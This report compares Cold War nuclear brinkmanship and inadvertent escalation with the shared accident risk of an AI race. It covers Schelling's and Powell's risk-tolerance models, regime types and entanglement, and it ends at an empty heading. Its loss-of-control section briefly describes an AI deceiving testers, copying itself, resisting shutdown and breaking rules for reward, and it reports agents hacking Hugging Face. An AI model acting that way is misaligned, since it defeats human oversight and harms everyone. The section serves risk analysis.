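# Nuclear brinkmanship and inadvertent escalation as a model for shared AI catastrophe

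## Choosing a war and risking an accident

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of a disaster for both sides to make the other side give way. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in several crises during the first half of the Cold War, when both had nuclear weapons and neither wanted a nuclear war. Strategists of that period also worried about inadvertent escalation, in which the unintended effects of deliberate actions make a conflict worse, possibly to the point of nuclear use. Researchers now use nuclear history to think about artificial intelligence (AI), and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The comparison appeals partly because governments and companies hurrying to build very capable AI may be accepting some chance of a catastrophe that none of them wants.

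Suppose that two leaders each want something from a neighbouring state. The first orders an invasion because her generals have told her that the army will win within a month, and she expects to be better off afterwards. The second sends warships to turn back the neighbour's merchant ships. He does not want a battle, and he knows that a nervous captain might fire too soon and that the neighbour has a nuclear-armed ally, but he thinks the chance of disaster is small. To predict either decision, an observer would need to know what the leader expected to gain. Predicting the blockade would also require knowing the second leader's risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of disaster he will accept rather than give way.

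### Four routes to a disaster

The invasion is deliberate aggression, in which a leader uses force expecting to gain from it. In the blockade, the leader engages in deliberate risk-taking by knowingly doing something that might set off a disaster he does not want. If he hopes the risk of an incident at sea will frighten the neighbour into concessions, he is practising brinkmanship, because he is using the danger to apply pressure. If he only wants to keep weapons out of a port, and would gladly remove every chance of a collision if he could, the danger is a side effect he accepts. The difference matters for AI because a company that rushes a system into use is rarely trying to scare anyone with the possibility that the system will fail.

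In inadvertent escalation, the leader intends the action but fails to see how the adversary will take it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation, gives the example of Korea in 1950. United Nations forces drove into North Korea after dismissing the possibility that China would respond by entering the war. Chinese leaders had signalled too subtly that they would fight, and they did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China sent its army in, and the war went on for two more years.

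A pure accident starts with an event that no one in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

RAND's analysts use three categories where this account uses four. They class both invasions and brinkmanship as deliberate escalation and separate them by motive: some actions are meant to gain a direct advantage, others to signal what may happen if the opponent does not yield. That is sensible for most military purposes, but this account must distinguish more sharply between wanting a war and accepting the risk of one, because its whole argument depends on that difference.

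The categories also call for different precautions. A threat of retaliation may stop a leader who is planning an attack, but it does not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the leader does not realize that the action is escalatory. Preventing that requires better information, while preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, good procedures and well-trained crews. These precautions can conflict. Measures to deter an attack may make accidents more likely, as *Dangerous Thresholds* warns, and gestures meant to calm an adversary may look like an unwillingness to fight.

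Real crises mix deliberate choices with accidents. A government may order a blockade, a captain may open fire by mistake, and the other government may then deliberately retaliate. Analysts at CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, point out that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are historically rare. This is a fair objection to the idea that states slide into war while their leaders look on helplessly, but a weaker objection to worries about brinkmanship. In 1940 the stray bombs were an accident and the raid on Berlin was an authorised response to them, so a list of unauthorised wars would leave out the accident's role.

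### The AI race and loss of control

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build much more capable AI. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI able to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which might follow soon after, would be far more capable. Many people in the United States believe that a race against China has already begun. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so the word "race" may describe American fears better than Chinese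 plans. Hatz found that scholars also tend to avoid calling the competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a specific weapon. "Technology race" is the more common term.

How much the winner would gain is uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the first to reach AGI would secure decisive dominance and leave the runner-up with almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) responds to arguments of this kind by saying that such an advantage is not obvious. A government that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to hurry even if it is mistaken, so beliefs about the advantage may explain behaviour better than its actual size.

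Loss of control means that an advanced AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. It could begin with an ordinary problem in training, in which developers reward a system for behaviour they like but cannot tell from that behaviour what goal it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but a much more capable system with the wrong goal could be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system would have a reason to deceive its testers, copy itself elsewhere or resist being switched off. Besides being capable enough, the system would need a tendency to use its abilities against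 human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

Some of the conditions for an accident have already appeared. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the 2026 incident in which agents from the AI company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Humanity did not lose control of the world in that incident, but it undercuts the idea that an AI system will follow a rule if it understands it.

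Loss of control is comparable to a nuclear disaster because both involve shared accident risk, the chance of a disaster nobody intends that would harm rivals as well as whoever caused it. When an ordinary investment fails, the investor loses the money. Tan stresses that a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would harm both the winner and the loser of the race. Staying out of the race would not offer protection either.

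AI competition could also lead to an actual nuclear crisis. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, and they worry in particular about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. This report compares nuclear brinkmanship with a different danger, a disaster caused by an AI system itself.

The four categories apply fairly well to AI. A state that uses AI to attack its neighbour commits deliberate aggression. A company that shortens its safety tests to stay ahead, knowing what the tests are for, takes a deliberate risk. If it announces a breakthrough to please investors and a rival abandons its own tests in alarm, the effect resembles inadvertent escalation. A technician whose error lets a dangerous system out of a sealed test environment causes an accident, though the company's decision to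 hurry may have contributed to the error. RAND's analysts noticed the same overlap in military affairs, where a policy that is not itself escalatory can make accidents more likely.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. The survey is old for such a fast-moving field, but experts still disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that their typical judgements of expected harm were fairly close together, but that they disagreed sharply about how probable catastrophe was. Misalignment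 was among the harder risks to agree on, because there are no past cases to calculate a rate from.

This uncertainty makes risk tolerance difficult to observe. A government that would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe will race if it believes the chance is 1%. A rival that would accept up to 10% will stop if it believes the chance is 15%. An outsider who saw only their conduct would wrongly conclude that the first government tolerates more risk. Anyone who claims that a certain kind of regime is reckless about AI therefore has to show that its leaders accept more risk, not merely that they believe the risk is lower.

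### Kinds of regime

Governments differ in how far others can restrain the leader. In a democracy, voters can choose and remove the government in competitive elections. In an institutionalised autocracy, voters can't do this, but a party, army or other body can constrain or remove the leader. A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one leader dominates decisions and no such body can reliably do either. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, give Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party as institutionalised autocracies, and Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko and Iraq under Saddam Hussein as personalist ones. A personalist regime can also have a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin's Soviet Union did. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, count it as personalist because one man ultimately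 dominated it.

Researchers who group all autocracies together can miss important differences among them. Earlier studies mostly compared democracies with non-democracies and found that regime type made little difference to whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. When Way and Weeks separated personalist regimes from the rest, they found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

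Personalism is a matter of degree. Blattman and colleagues sort autocracies into two groups for their statistics, but acknowledge that leaders can accumulate personal power gradually, without crossing a sharp threshold. In their account, both Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have removed institutional checks, though Russia's autocracy was never as institutionalised as China's. A country's label may therefore depend on the year and the measure. Frantz reports in *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* that personalism has also risen among democracies in recent years. A democracy with a dominant leader is not a personalist regime in the sense used here, but it may share some of the same weaknesses.

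### Two separate questions

War-initiation research, the statistical and case research on which states and leaders start armed conflicts, may be the wrong evidence for judging which regimes would handle AI most dangerously, though people often use it for that purpose. It compares regimes directly, and some of it links personalist rule to a greater readiness to use force. Blattman and colleagues summarise a plausible explanation, which is that an unconstrained autocrat arguably bears less of the burden of war and may keep more of the benefits. But the research identifies leaders who expect to gain from starting a war, and nobody sets out to cause an accident. The explanation also may not apply to AI. A dictator can leave conscripts and taxpayers to bear the burden of a lost war, but he could not escape a loss of control over AI that harmed everyone. He might still be reckless, perhaps because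 his subordinates are afraid to bring him bad news, but showing that would take evidence about how leaders treat accident risks rather than which wars they started.

Two questions need separate answers: whether nuclear brinkmanship and inadvertent escalation are a better model for an AI race than war-initiation research is, and whether some kinds of regime tolerate more shared accident risk than others. On the first, the disaster would be shared in both cases, which supports the nuclear comparison, but the difference in timescale may weaken it. *Dangerous Thresholds* excludes arms races because they mostly run over long periods, in which governments have ample opportunity for deliberate decisions.

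Whether the nuclear comparison fits an AI race and whether regime type affects accident risk are separate questions. The comparison could fit well even if competition pushed every government towards the same gamble, so that regime type made no difference. In Tan's model of the race, for instance, the pressure to move first comes from the prize and the fear of losing it, and the players' political systems are not a factor. Conversely, personalist leaders might run greater accident risks than other leaders with reactors, pathogens and AI, even if an AI race had little in common with a nuclear crisis.

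## How brinkmanship works in theory

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon both have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Neither could then protect itself from the other. They would still have disputes, over Berlin for example, but it was not obvious how either could use its arsenal to get its way. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a leader's threat to start a war that would destroy her own country is hard to believe. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this the credibility problem and reads much of nuclear theory as an attempt to solve it.

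Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel Prize, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to cause a disaster may still credibly threaten to make one more likely. A sane person might accept a 1% chance of destruction to keep a city, though nobody would choose certain destruction. Schelling used the term "the threat that leaves something to chance" for a threat to do something that might set off a disaster without anyone deciding to cause it. He developed the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

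### Two climbers on a rope

Pauly and McDermott, political scientists who revised Schelling's theory in 2022/23, retell his story of two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither climber can frighten the other by threatening to push him off, because both would die. But the ground slopes towards the drop and has loose gravel on it, so one climber can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance about. He does not want to fall, but he is endangering them both, and his companion may give in to make him stop.

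The slope and the loose gravel are essential to the story because they mean neither climber can tell which step will cause a fall. If the ground were firm and level right up to a sharp edge, each climber would know exactly where to stop, and his companion would have no reason to worry as he walked toward the edge.

In a nuclear crisis, war could start through things that leaders cannot fully control, such as nervous pilots, faulty radars and officers who misread their orders. Leaders can raise this risk by putting more forces on alert or moving them closer to the enemy. Schelling thought the purest real example was "buzzing", in which a fighter pilot flies dangerously close to another aircraft. In a passage quoted in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, he defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". The risk has to be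 recognisable because one that the opponent doesn't notice endangers both sides for nothing.

In July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Schelling sent President John F. Kennedy a memo recommending something similar. Western troops could not hold the city against the much larger forces around it. In the memo, which Gavin (2026) describes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling wrote that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to raise the risk for Moscow rather than to win the battle, and that it should be prepared to explode one on Soviet territory as a demonstration. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the idea was foolish. He argued that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve,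 until one side decided that it made more sense to strike first in earnest.

Nitze's objection shows one way the story of the climbers is too simple. The climbers can watch each other's feet, but a government that detects a nuclear explosion on its territory may not be able to tell whether it is a signal or the start of an all-out attack. Gavin also points out that Schelling was giving two kinds of advice at about the same time. In a book on arms control written with Morton Halperin, Schelling looked for ways to make an unwanted war less likely. But brinkmanship requires that some danger remain, so a government that hopes to gain from it has a reason not to make its forces perfectly safe.

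### The highest risk worth running

The story leaves open how close to the edge a climber will go. Powell, a political scientist who built mathematical models of brinkmanship, addresses this question by comparing three possible endings to a crisis. The leader may win, she may submit, or events may go out of control and end in disaster. These endings are worth w, s and d to her, where w is the highest value and d the lowest.

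Suppose the leader knows that the other side will give way if she accepts a probability r of disaster. Her expected payoff from standing firm is

(1 − r) × w + r × d

and she should stand firm as long as this is at least as good as s. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

r ≤ (w − s) / (w − d).

The right-hand side is her risk tolerance, which Powell calls "resolve". He writes the losses from submission and disaster as positive numbers, so his formula has plus signs where this one has minus signs, but the two are equivalent.

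Suppose a leader values winning at 10, submitting at 0 and disaster at −990. The formula gives 10/1,000, or 1%. At that risk, the 99% chance of winning adds 9.9 to her expected payoff and the 1% chance of disaster subtracts 9.9, leaving 0, the same as submitting. At a risk of 2%, her expected payoff would be −10, so she should back down.

Doubling all three numbers would still give 1%, because the result depends on her loss from submitting as a share of her loss from disaster, with both losses measured against winning. The formula doesn't require her to enjoy danger. Powell complains that critics often misunderstand this and treat the caution of real leaders as evidence against the theory. In his account, leaders are very reluctant to raise the risk but may be even more reluctant to give way.

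A leader will usually run much less risk than her tolerance allows. The formula assumes that she is sure to win if she avoids disaster, but in a real crisis the other side may hold out longer. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. If one government will hold on until the risk reaches 4% and the other until it reaches 2%, the crisis ends at 2%, when the more cautious government quits, and both have run a 2% risk. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but here the loser runs the same risk as the winner, which is a good reason to bid low. In one of Powell's examples, each government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's tolerance is 10% or less. A government whose own tolerance is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

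Uncertainty about the other side also makes a crisis possible. If both governments know which of them will accept more risk, the one that will accept less gives way at the start, because holding out would only expose it to danger before it lost. Crises happen when each thinks it may be the more determined. Powell shows that as one government comes to look tougher to its rival, the danger first rises, because it becomes harder to guess who would outlast whom, and then falls as the rival becomes convinced that it would lose.

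This complicates comparisons between regimes. A dictator known to be reckless might repeatedly get his way without a serious crisis, while one only rumoured to be reckless might have several. Higher risk tolerance could therefore lead to more concessions from other countries without leading to more near-disasters.

It is also hard to infer a leader's risk tolerance from who backed down. In Powell's earlier model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), the more resolute state does not always win, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win. In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Schram and Kenkel broadly find that more resolute actors take greater risks. But they doubt that crises are purely contests in risk-taking, because states also use limited force, which can change the political outcome as well as the danger.

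### Four routes from regime type to risk

Regime type is not a term in the formula, but it could matter in four ways. Each is a hypothesis about how some leaders might differ from others. The table illustrates them with invented numbers, and its first row shows the leader from the example above.

| Leader | Winning (w) | Submitting (s) | Disaster (d) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
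| Baseline | 10 | 0 | −990 | 1% |
| Would lose power by conceding | 10 | −90 | −990 | 10% |
| Insulated from the disaster | 10 | 0 | −90 | 10% |
| Badly informed | 10 | 0 | −990 | 1%, but she misjudges the actual risk |
| Weak control over the armed forces | 10 | 0 | −990 | 1%, but the same order creates more risk |

A leader who would lose power by conceding has more reason to refuse. If submission is worth −90 to her, the formula gives 100/1,000, so she will accept a 10% chance of disaster, even though disaster is as bad for her as for the baseline leader. Powell similarly argues that the government of a small nuclear state will generally accept more risk to stay in power than the United States will accept to overthrow it.

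It is unclear which kind of regime this route should make more dangerous. Leaders whom voters or a ruling party can remove may be more likely to fall after a humiliating defeat, but a personalist leader might have much more to lose, such as his freedom or his life. For example, if conceding gives a personalist leader a 10% chance of a fate worth −900 and a prime minister a 90% chance of a retirement worth −100, conceding has an expected value of −90 for both, so they accept the same risk.

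Insulation raises a leader's tolerance for risk by making the disaster less bad for her. A leader with a deep bunker and little concern for the people outside it might value the disaster at −90 instead of −990, which makes her tolerance 10/100, or 10% again. This route is closest to the argument about unconstrained autocrats in war-initiation research, and it has the same limit. Insulation should matter little in a disaster that no leader can escape, unless she wrongly believes that she would survive.

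Missile defence is a physical form of insulation. Powell assumes that it reduces the expected harm from a nuclear attack in proportion to its effectiveness. In the example, a system that prevented about 91% of the harm would turn −990 into −90. In his model, if a small nuclear state starts out more determined than the United States, a defence makes the United States press harder and makes a nuclear attack on the United States more likely, unless the defence is almost perfect. The Americans in the model run more risk because they correctly judge that they have less to lose, not because they overestimate their defences. Insulated leaders may be dangerous for the same reason, even if they are well informed and calm.

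The leader who fears losing power and the leader who is safe in her bunker both accept a 10% risk. A rival might not be able to tell them apart during a crisis, but they would respond to different offers. A deal that let the frightened leader keep her office might bring her tolerance back down to 1%. It would do nothing for the insulated leader, because her office was never in danger.

A badly informed leader may take risks she would reject if she understood them. Suppose the baseline leader thinks standing firm carries a 0.5% chance of disaster when the true figure is 5%. She stands firm because 0.5% is within her limit of 1%. Her real expected payoff is −40, while conceding would have given her 0. Subordinates who are afraid to report bad news could cause this kind of mistake, and personalist regimes may have more such subordinates. But a leader can also overestimate a danger and concede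 too soon, so bad information makes a regime more dangerous only if its errors lean towards optimism.

Weak control over the armed forces makes the same order more dangerous. Putting missiles on alert might create a 0.5% chance of disaster for one government, but a 3% chance for another whose equipment is unreliable and whose officers ignore procedures. However, Powell cites work by the economist Barry Nalebuff which suggests that the second government may not cause more danger overall. If danger builds up faster in a crisis, leaders who realise this will quit sooner, and in Nalebuff's model the total risk they run stays the same.

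In Nalebuff's model, leaders know how dangerous the crisis is and can stop at any moment. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) instead models a conventional war that continues until one side wins or it turns nuclear by accident. The danger at each moment is greater if the states are accident-prone or have given more people authority to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose that on any day a war has a 10% chance of ending conventionally and a 0.1% chance of turning nuclear. The probability that it eventually turns nuclear is 0.1/(0.1 + 10), or about 1%. If weak control over the weapons triples the daily danger, that probability rises to nearly 3%. So weak control should matter most when leaders do not know about it, or when they have started something they cannot easily stop.

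Schram's model also gives a reason not to confuse aggression with a tolerance for accidents. Longer wars leave more time for things to go wrong, so a leader who is worried about nuclear escalation may use more force to finish quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively. If so, a researcher who coded that decision as reckless may have misread an attempt to limit the risk of escalation.

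The same regime could also have opposing effects on a leader's tolerance for risk. A personalist leader who cannot be dismissed may find it easier to concede, which lowers his tolerance, but his insulation from the consequences raises it. The theory does not determine which effect is larger, so later sections present evidence from statistics and case histories.

### Chance events and human choices

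In Schelling's theory, the element of chance must come from outside the threatener's control. In a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott discuss at length, Powell argued that leaders who stay in control and behave rationally will always stop short of a war that destroys them. A limited attack will remain limited because neither side has any reason to take the last step, so there is no danger of all-out war for anyone to exploit. Powell concluded that the danger must come from accidents or irrational acts. Choice and chance conflict, in his view, because the more control leaders have over the decision, the less is left to chance.

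Pauly and McDermott reply that choice and chance can coexist, because the people making the choices are themselves unpredictable. They object that Schelling's theory treats escalation after an accident as almost automatic, when someone normally has to decide what to do next. Even an accidental nuclear explosion would not become a nuclear war unless somebody retaliated. In their version of the cliff, a climber who slips lands on a ledge some way down, perhaps injured, and must then decide whether to climb back up or go further down. His companion cannot be sure what he will do, and the climber may not know either.

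They identify three sources of risk: accidents, self-control and control of others. Accidents include mechanical failures, misaimed warning shots and mistakes such as an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Leaders can make accidents more likely by raising alert levels, but they tend to overestimate both their own control over events and their enemies' unity and discipline. A leader with both biases might approve a dangerous manoeuvre because she trusts her own forces, then treat an enemy pilot's blunder as a deliberate attack.

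Problems of self-control arise when a leader still has the authority to decide but acts out of panic, anger or a wish for revenge. False alarms also count, because the leader chooses to act, but on a mistaken belief. In their opening essay for *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a debate about their article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), Pauly and McDermott say that anger makes people readier to take risks and more confident of victory, while fear makes them more cautious. This is a serious problem for the formula, which treats the payoffs as fixed. If a public humiliation makes submission feel far worse, a leader's risk tolerance will rise during the crisis. Pauly and McDermott suggest that Vladimir Putin may not know in advance what he would do if Ukraine's supporters crossed one of his red lines.

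Control of others is a problem when someone other than the leader can make the decision. A government may have authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or an officer may disobey. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force's bombers, Arthur Harris, received clear instructions to concentrate on oil and transport targets in Germany but kept bombing cities. Pauly and McDermott also include limited war here. A government in full control of its own forces may still cross a line that matters to the enemy, and the enemy then decides what happens next.

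These three sources partly overlap with the four routes. Problems with controlling others are the fourth route, and false alarms are an extreme case of bad information. Anger and panic are harder to place because individuals could feel them under any political system. Regime type would matter here if some regimes tended to select more impulsive leaders or had fewer people able to restrain them. Pauly and McDermott recommend rules that stop any one person from ordering a nuclear launch alone, and procedures that give leaders time to check their information.

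Their emphasis on choice has historical support. Many strategists took the outbreak of the First World War as the classic example of leaders losing control of events. Hymans and colleagues recall the historian Marc Trachtenberg's opposing argument that the German chancellor and others had given up on peace after weeks of exhausting negotiation. He called this an abdication of control rather than a loss of it. Other historians dispute his reading, but if he is right, a search for technical failures would miss the crucial decision to let events take their course.

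Human choice can make a crisis less dangerous as well as more. Marika Landau-Wells, a political scientist who took part in the same debate, points out that brinkmanship depends on what the target believes. The risk of a collision between two aircraft is less frightening, and gives less leverage, if the target knows that a leader can still choose restraint afterward. The threat becomes more believable if the target thinks the leader might lash out in anger. Taking psychology into account therefore rules out some of the paths to nuclear war that Schelling's theory allowed and adds others.

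Joshua Rovner, another participant, doubts that threats of this kind give any leverage. Leaders tend to see their enemies as competent, so they may not believe that an enemy is about to lose control of its forces. If a leader pretends to be mad and a rival believes it, the rival has no reason to trust any promise of peace that comes with the threat. Vague threats may also look weak, since a determined government would presumably say what it planned to do. Rovner adds that leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons have become surprisingly cautious about nuclear ones, and that nearly eight decades have passed without a nuclear war.

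Pauly and McDermott accept much of this in principle but think the overall effect is still unclear. The long absence of nuclear war is reassuring, though it is also what one would expect if the risk in each crisis had been real but small. Rovner's doubts about leverage matter less for the comparison with AI than they first appear to, because a company that hurries is rarely seeking leverage, and a leader who wrongly thinks danger will bring concessions still creates the danger.

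Some successes that look like brinkmanship may have another cause. Some scholars think conventional force helps a state get its way in a nuclear crisis by raising the risk of nuclear war, while others think limited military success can be enough. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to succeed, a state needs both a limited military option that respects certain escalation thresholds and a strong ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. On this view, the state does better by keeping the danger down while it changes the military situation. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) combines the effects of risk and military power in one model, which allows for a trade-off some leaders have faced in real crises, where using more power also means running more risk.

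### When the theory applies

Powell sets two conditions for brinkmanship. There must be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving way, and their actions must be able to make that outcome more likely without anyone choosing it. These conditions exclude conflicts in which one side would rather die than concede, and conflicts in which leaders have complete control over what happens.

Nuclear crises differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions. In 2019, the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald proposed that researchers stop looking for a single logic behind all of them. They sort crises into four types, based on whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation.

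| Type of crisis | Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first? | Can leaders control escalation? | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | No | Yes | Lowest | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | Moderate, from deliberate use | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | No | No | Moderate, from uncontrolled escalation | Cuba, 1962 |
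| Firestorm | Yes | No | Highest | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

A state may be tempted to strike first because it could destroy most of its opponent's weapons, or because it is weaker and fears losing its own if it waits. The temptation may also come from a strategy that relies on threatening to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Control over escalation depends on factors such as reliable command arrangements, red lines that both sides understand and good communication. It is weaker when conventional forces are likely to hit or interfere with the enemy's nuclear forces.

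In a stability-instability crisis, leaders are confident that the conflict will not become nuclear, so they feel freer to use conventional force, and the stronger army has the advantage. In a staircase crisis, leaders may escalate towards nuclear war, but they choose each step. A firestorm is very dangerous because leaders have reasons to strike first and cannot be sure of controlling their forces. Schelling's theory best fits the remaining type, in which neither side would gain much from striking first. A deliberate nuclear attack is therefore unlikely, but neither side can rule out an accident or a misunderstanding. The outcome depends mainly on which side will accept more of that risk.

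Bell and Macdonald use "brinkmanship" for a set of conditions, whereas this report uses it for a way of behaving. The difference matters when judging leaders. A leader in a crisis that meets those conditions might do everything she could to reduce the danger, in which case she would not be practising brinkmanship in this report's sense. Another leader might practise it in a much safer crisis by trying to make that crisis more dangerous.

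The typology also affects how researchers should read statistics about crises. Leaders would be expected to enter a stability-instability crisis fairly willingly over something minor, because little can go wrong, but to risk a firestorm only for their most vital interests. Most crises in a large dataset may therefore be of the safer kind. A study that pooled them all could find that a leader's risk tolerance made little difference, even if it mattered a great deal in the few crises that nobody fully controlled.

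## How escalation can happen without anyone intending it

In brinkmanship, a leader raises the risk of disaster and wants the rival to notice, so that the danger serves as leverage. Inadvertent escalation involves no such leverage, and the leaders may not know the danger exists. If they don't, their risk tolerance is a poor guide to what they will do, because they cannot take the danger into account.

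### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, worked out how a war between NATO and the Soviet Union could become nuclear without either side intending it. He thought that ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without a freak accident or a government that preferred nuclear war. He set out the idea in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and developed it in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which studied the opposing forces in Europe during the 1980s.

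The process begins when one state attacks for conventional reasons and damages the enemy's nuclear forces, or the radars and air defences that protect them. The enemy cannot tell whether the damage is deliberate and has to consider that it may soon be unable to retaliate. It may therefore disperse its nuclear weapons, give more officers authority to fire them, or even use some. The first state sees the preparations and may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

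Posen identified three main causes of inadvertent escalation, which Johnson (2021) applies to newer weapons in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. For example, an air force that bombs radars to protect its pilots also clears a path for nuclear bombers. The second is the "fog of war", the confusion and missing information that make it hard to know what is happening. The third is offensive military doctrine, which favours striking deep into an enemy's territory, where many of its nuclear forces are. Commanders may also go further than their governments intended. In the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, Pauly and McDermott cite Posen's point that officers have routinely stretched offensive missions beyond what civilian leaders authorised.

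In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in Arctic waters off its northern coast. Attack submarines that could sink ships carrying American reinforcements to Europe used the same waters, so NATO had a conventional reason to hunt submarines there. Acton, Li and Zhao point out in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that a government may be unable to tell which kind of submarine its enemy is hunting.

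Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 attack submarines and 10 missile submarines, and that its enemy cannot tell the two types apart and sinks six submarines in a week. On average, two of the six will be missile submarines. Before the war, the government thought there was a 10% chance that the enemy would try to destroy its nuclear forces. If such losses are three times as likely when the enemy is targeting those forces, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second week of similar losses raises the probability to 50%, although the enemy's intentions have not changed.

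The government might send its remaining submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their bases. Both steps would protect the weapons but also look like preparations to fire. The enemy could reassure the government by calling off the hunt, but that would free the government's attack submarines to sink enemy convoys. Leaders are more likely to handle this trade-off well if they have thought about it before the war. Posen argued in 1982 that leaders on both sides had to recognise such pressures to guard against them.

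### Satellites and radars with two jobs

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, extended Posen's argument from weapons to the satellites, radars and transmitters that governments use to detect attacks and send orders. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), he warns that many of these systems support both nuclear and conventional operations, and that cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise missiles are making them easier to attack. He uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations that also weakens its nuclear ones. Acton describes three ways such attacks could lead to escalation.

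Crisis instability arises when a state fears losing its nuclear weapons. Russia's early-warning radars can also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb them to protect its satellites. Moscow could take this as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Spying could have the same effect, because computer code that only collects information may look like code designed for sabotage. American forces might also hit nuclear weapons by mistake, because some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

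In a case of misinterpreted warning, the victim fears being hit rather than disarmed. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are shooting them down. Russia then attacks the American early-warning system so that more of its missiles get through. Washington might think Moscow is blinding it before a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

The damage-limitation window can cause escalation even if nobody expects an immediate nuclear attack. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before launch and intercept others in flight. It would need satellites and other sensors to find mobile missiles. If China began to disable those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they would soon lose the ability to limit the damage, and feel they had to act at once. This pressure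 comes from American strategy and equipment, and would exist however democratic the government was.

Acton thinks a state is more likely to respond to an incidental attack by making nuclear threats, dispersing missiles or carrying out conventional strikes deeper inside enemy territory than by immediately launching nuclear weapons. Any of these lesser steps could still provoke a further response. He also argues, in *For Better or for Worse* (2019), that losing a warning radar is more alarming to a government that plans to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air than to one that plans to absorb the attack before firing.

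Governments can make the danger worse by dismissing it. Acton and colleagues write that officials and experts in China and Russia generally do not consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. This makes them less likely to take precautions in peacetime and more likely to assume the worst about an ambiguous attack in wartime. More people in the United States accept that the risk exists, but Acton and colleagues found little evidence that the Pentagon had fully allowed for it in buying equipment or planning for war.

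### The case against "use it or lose it"

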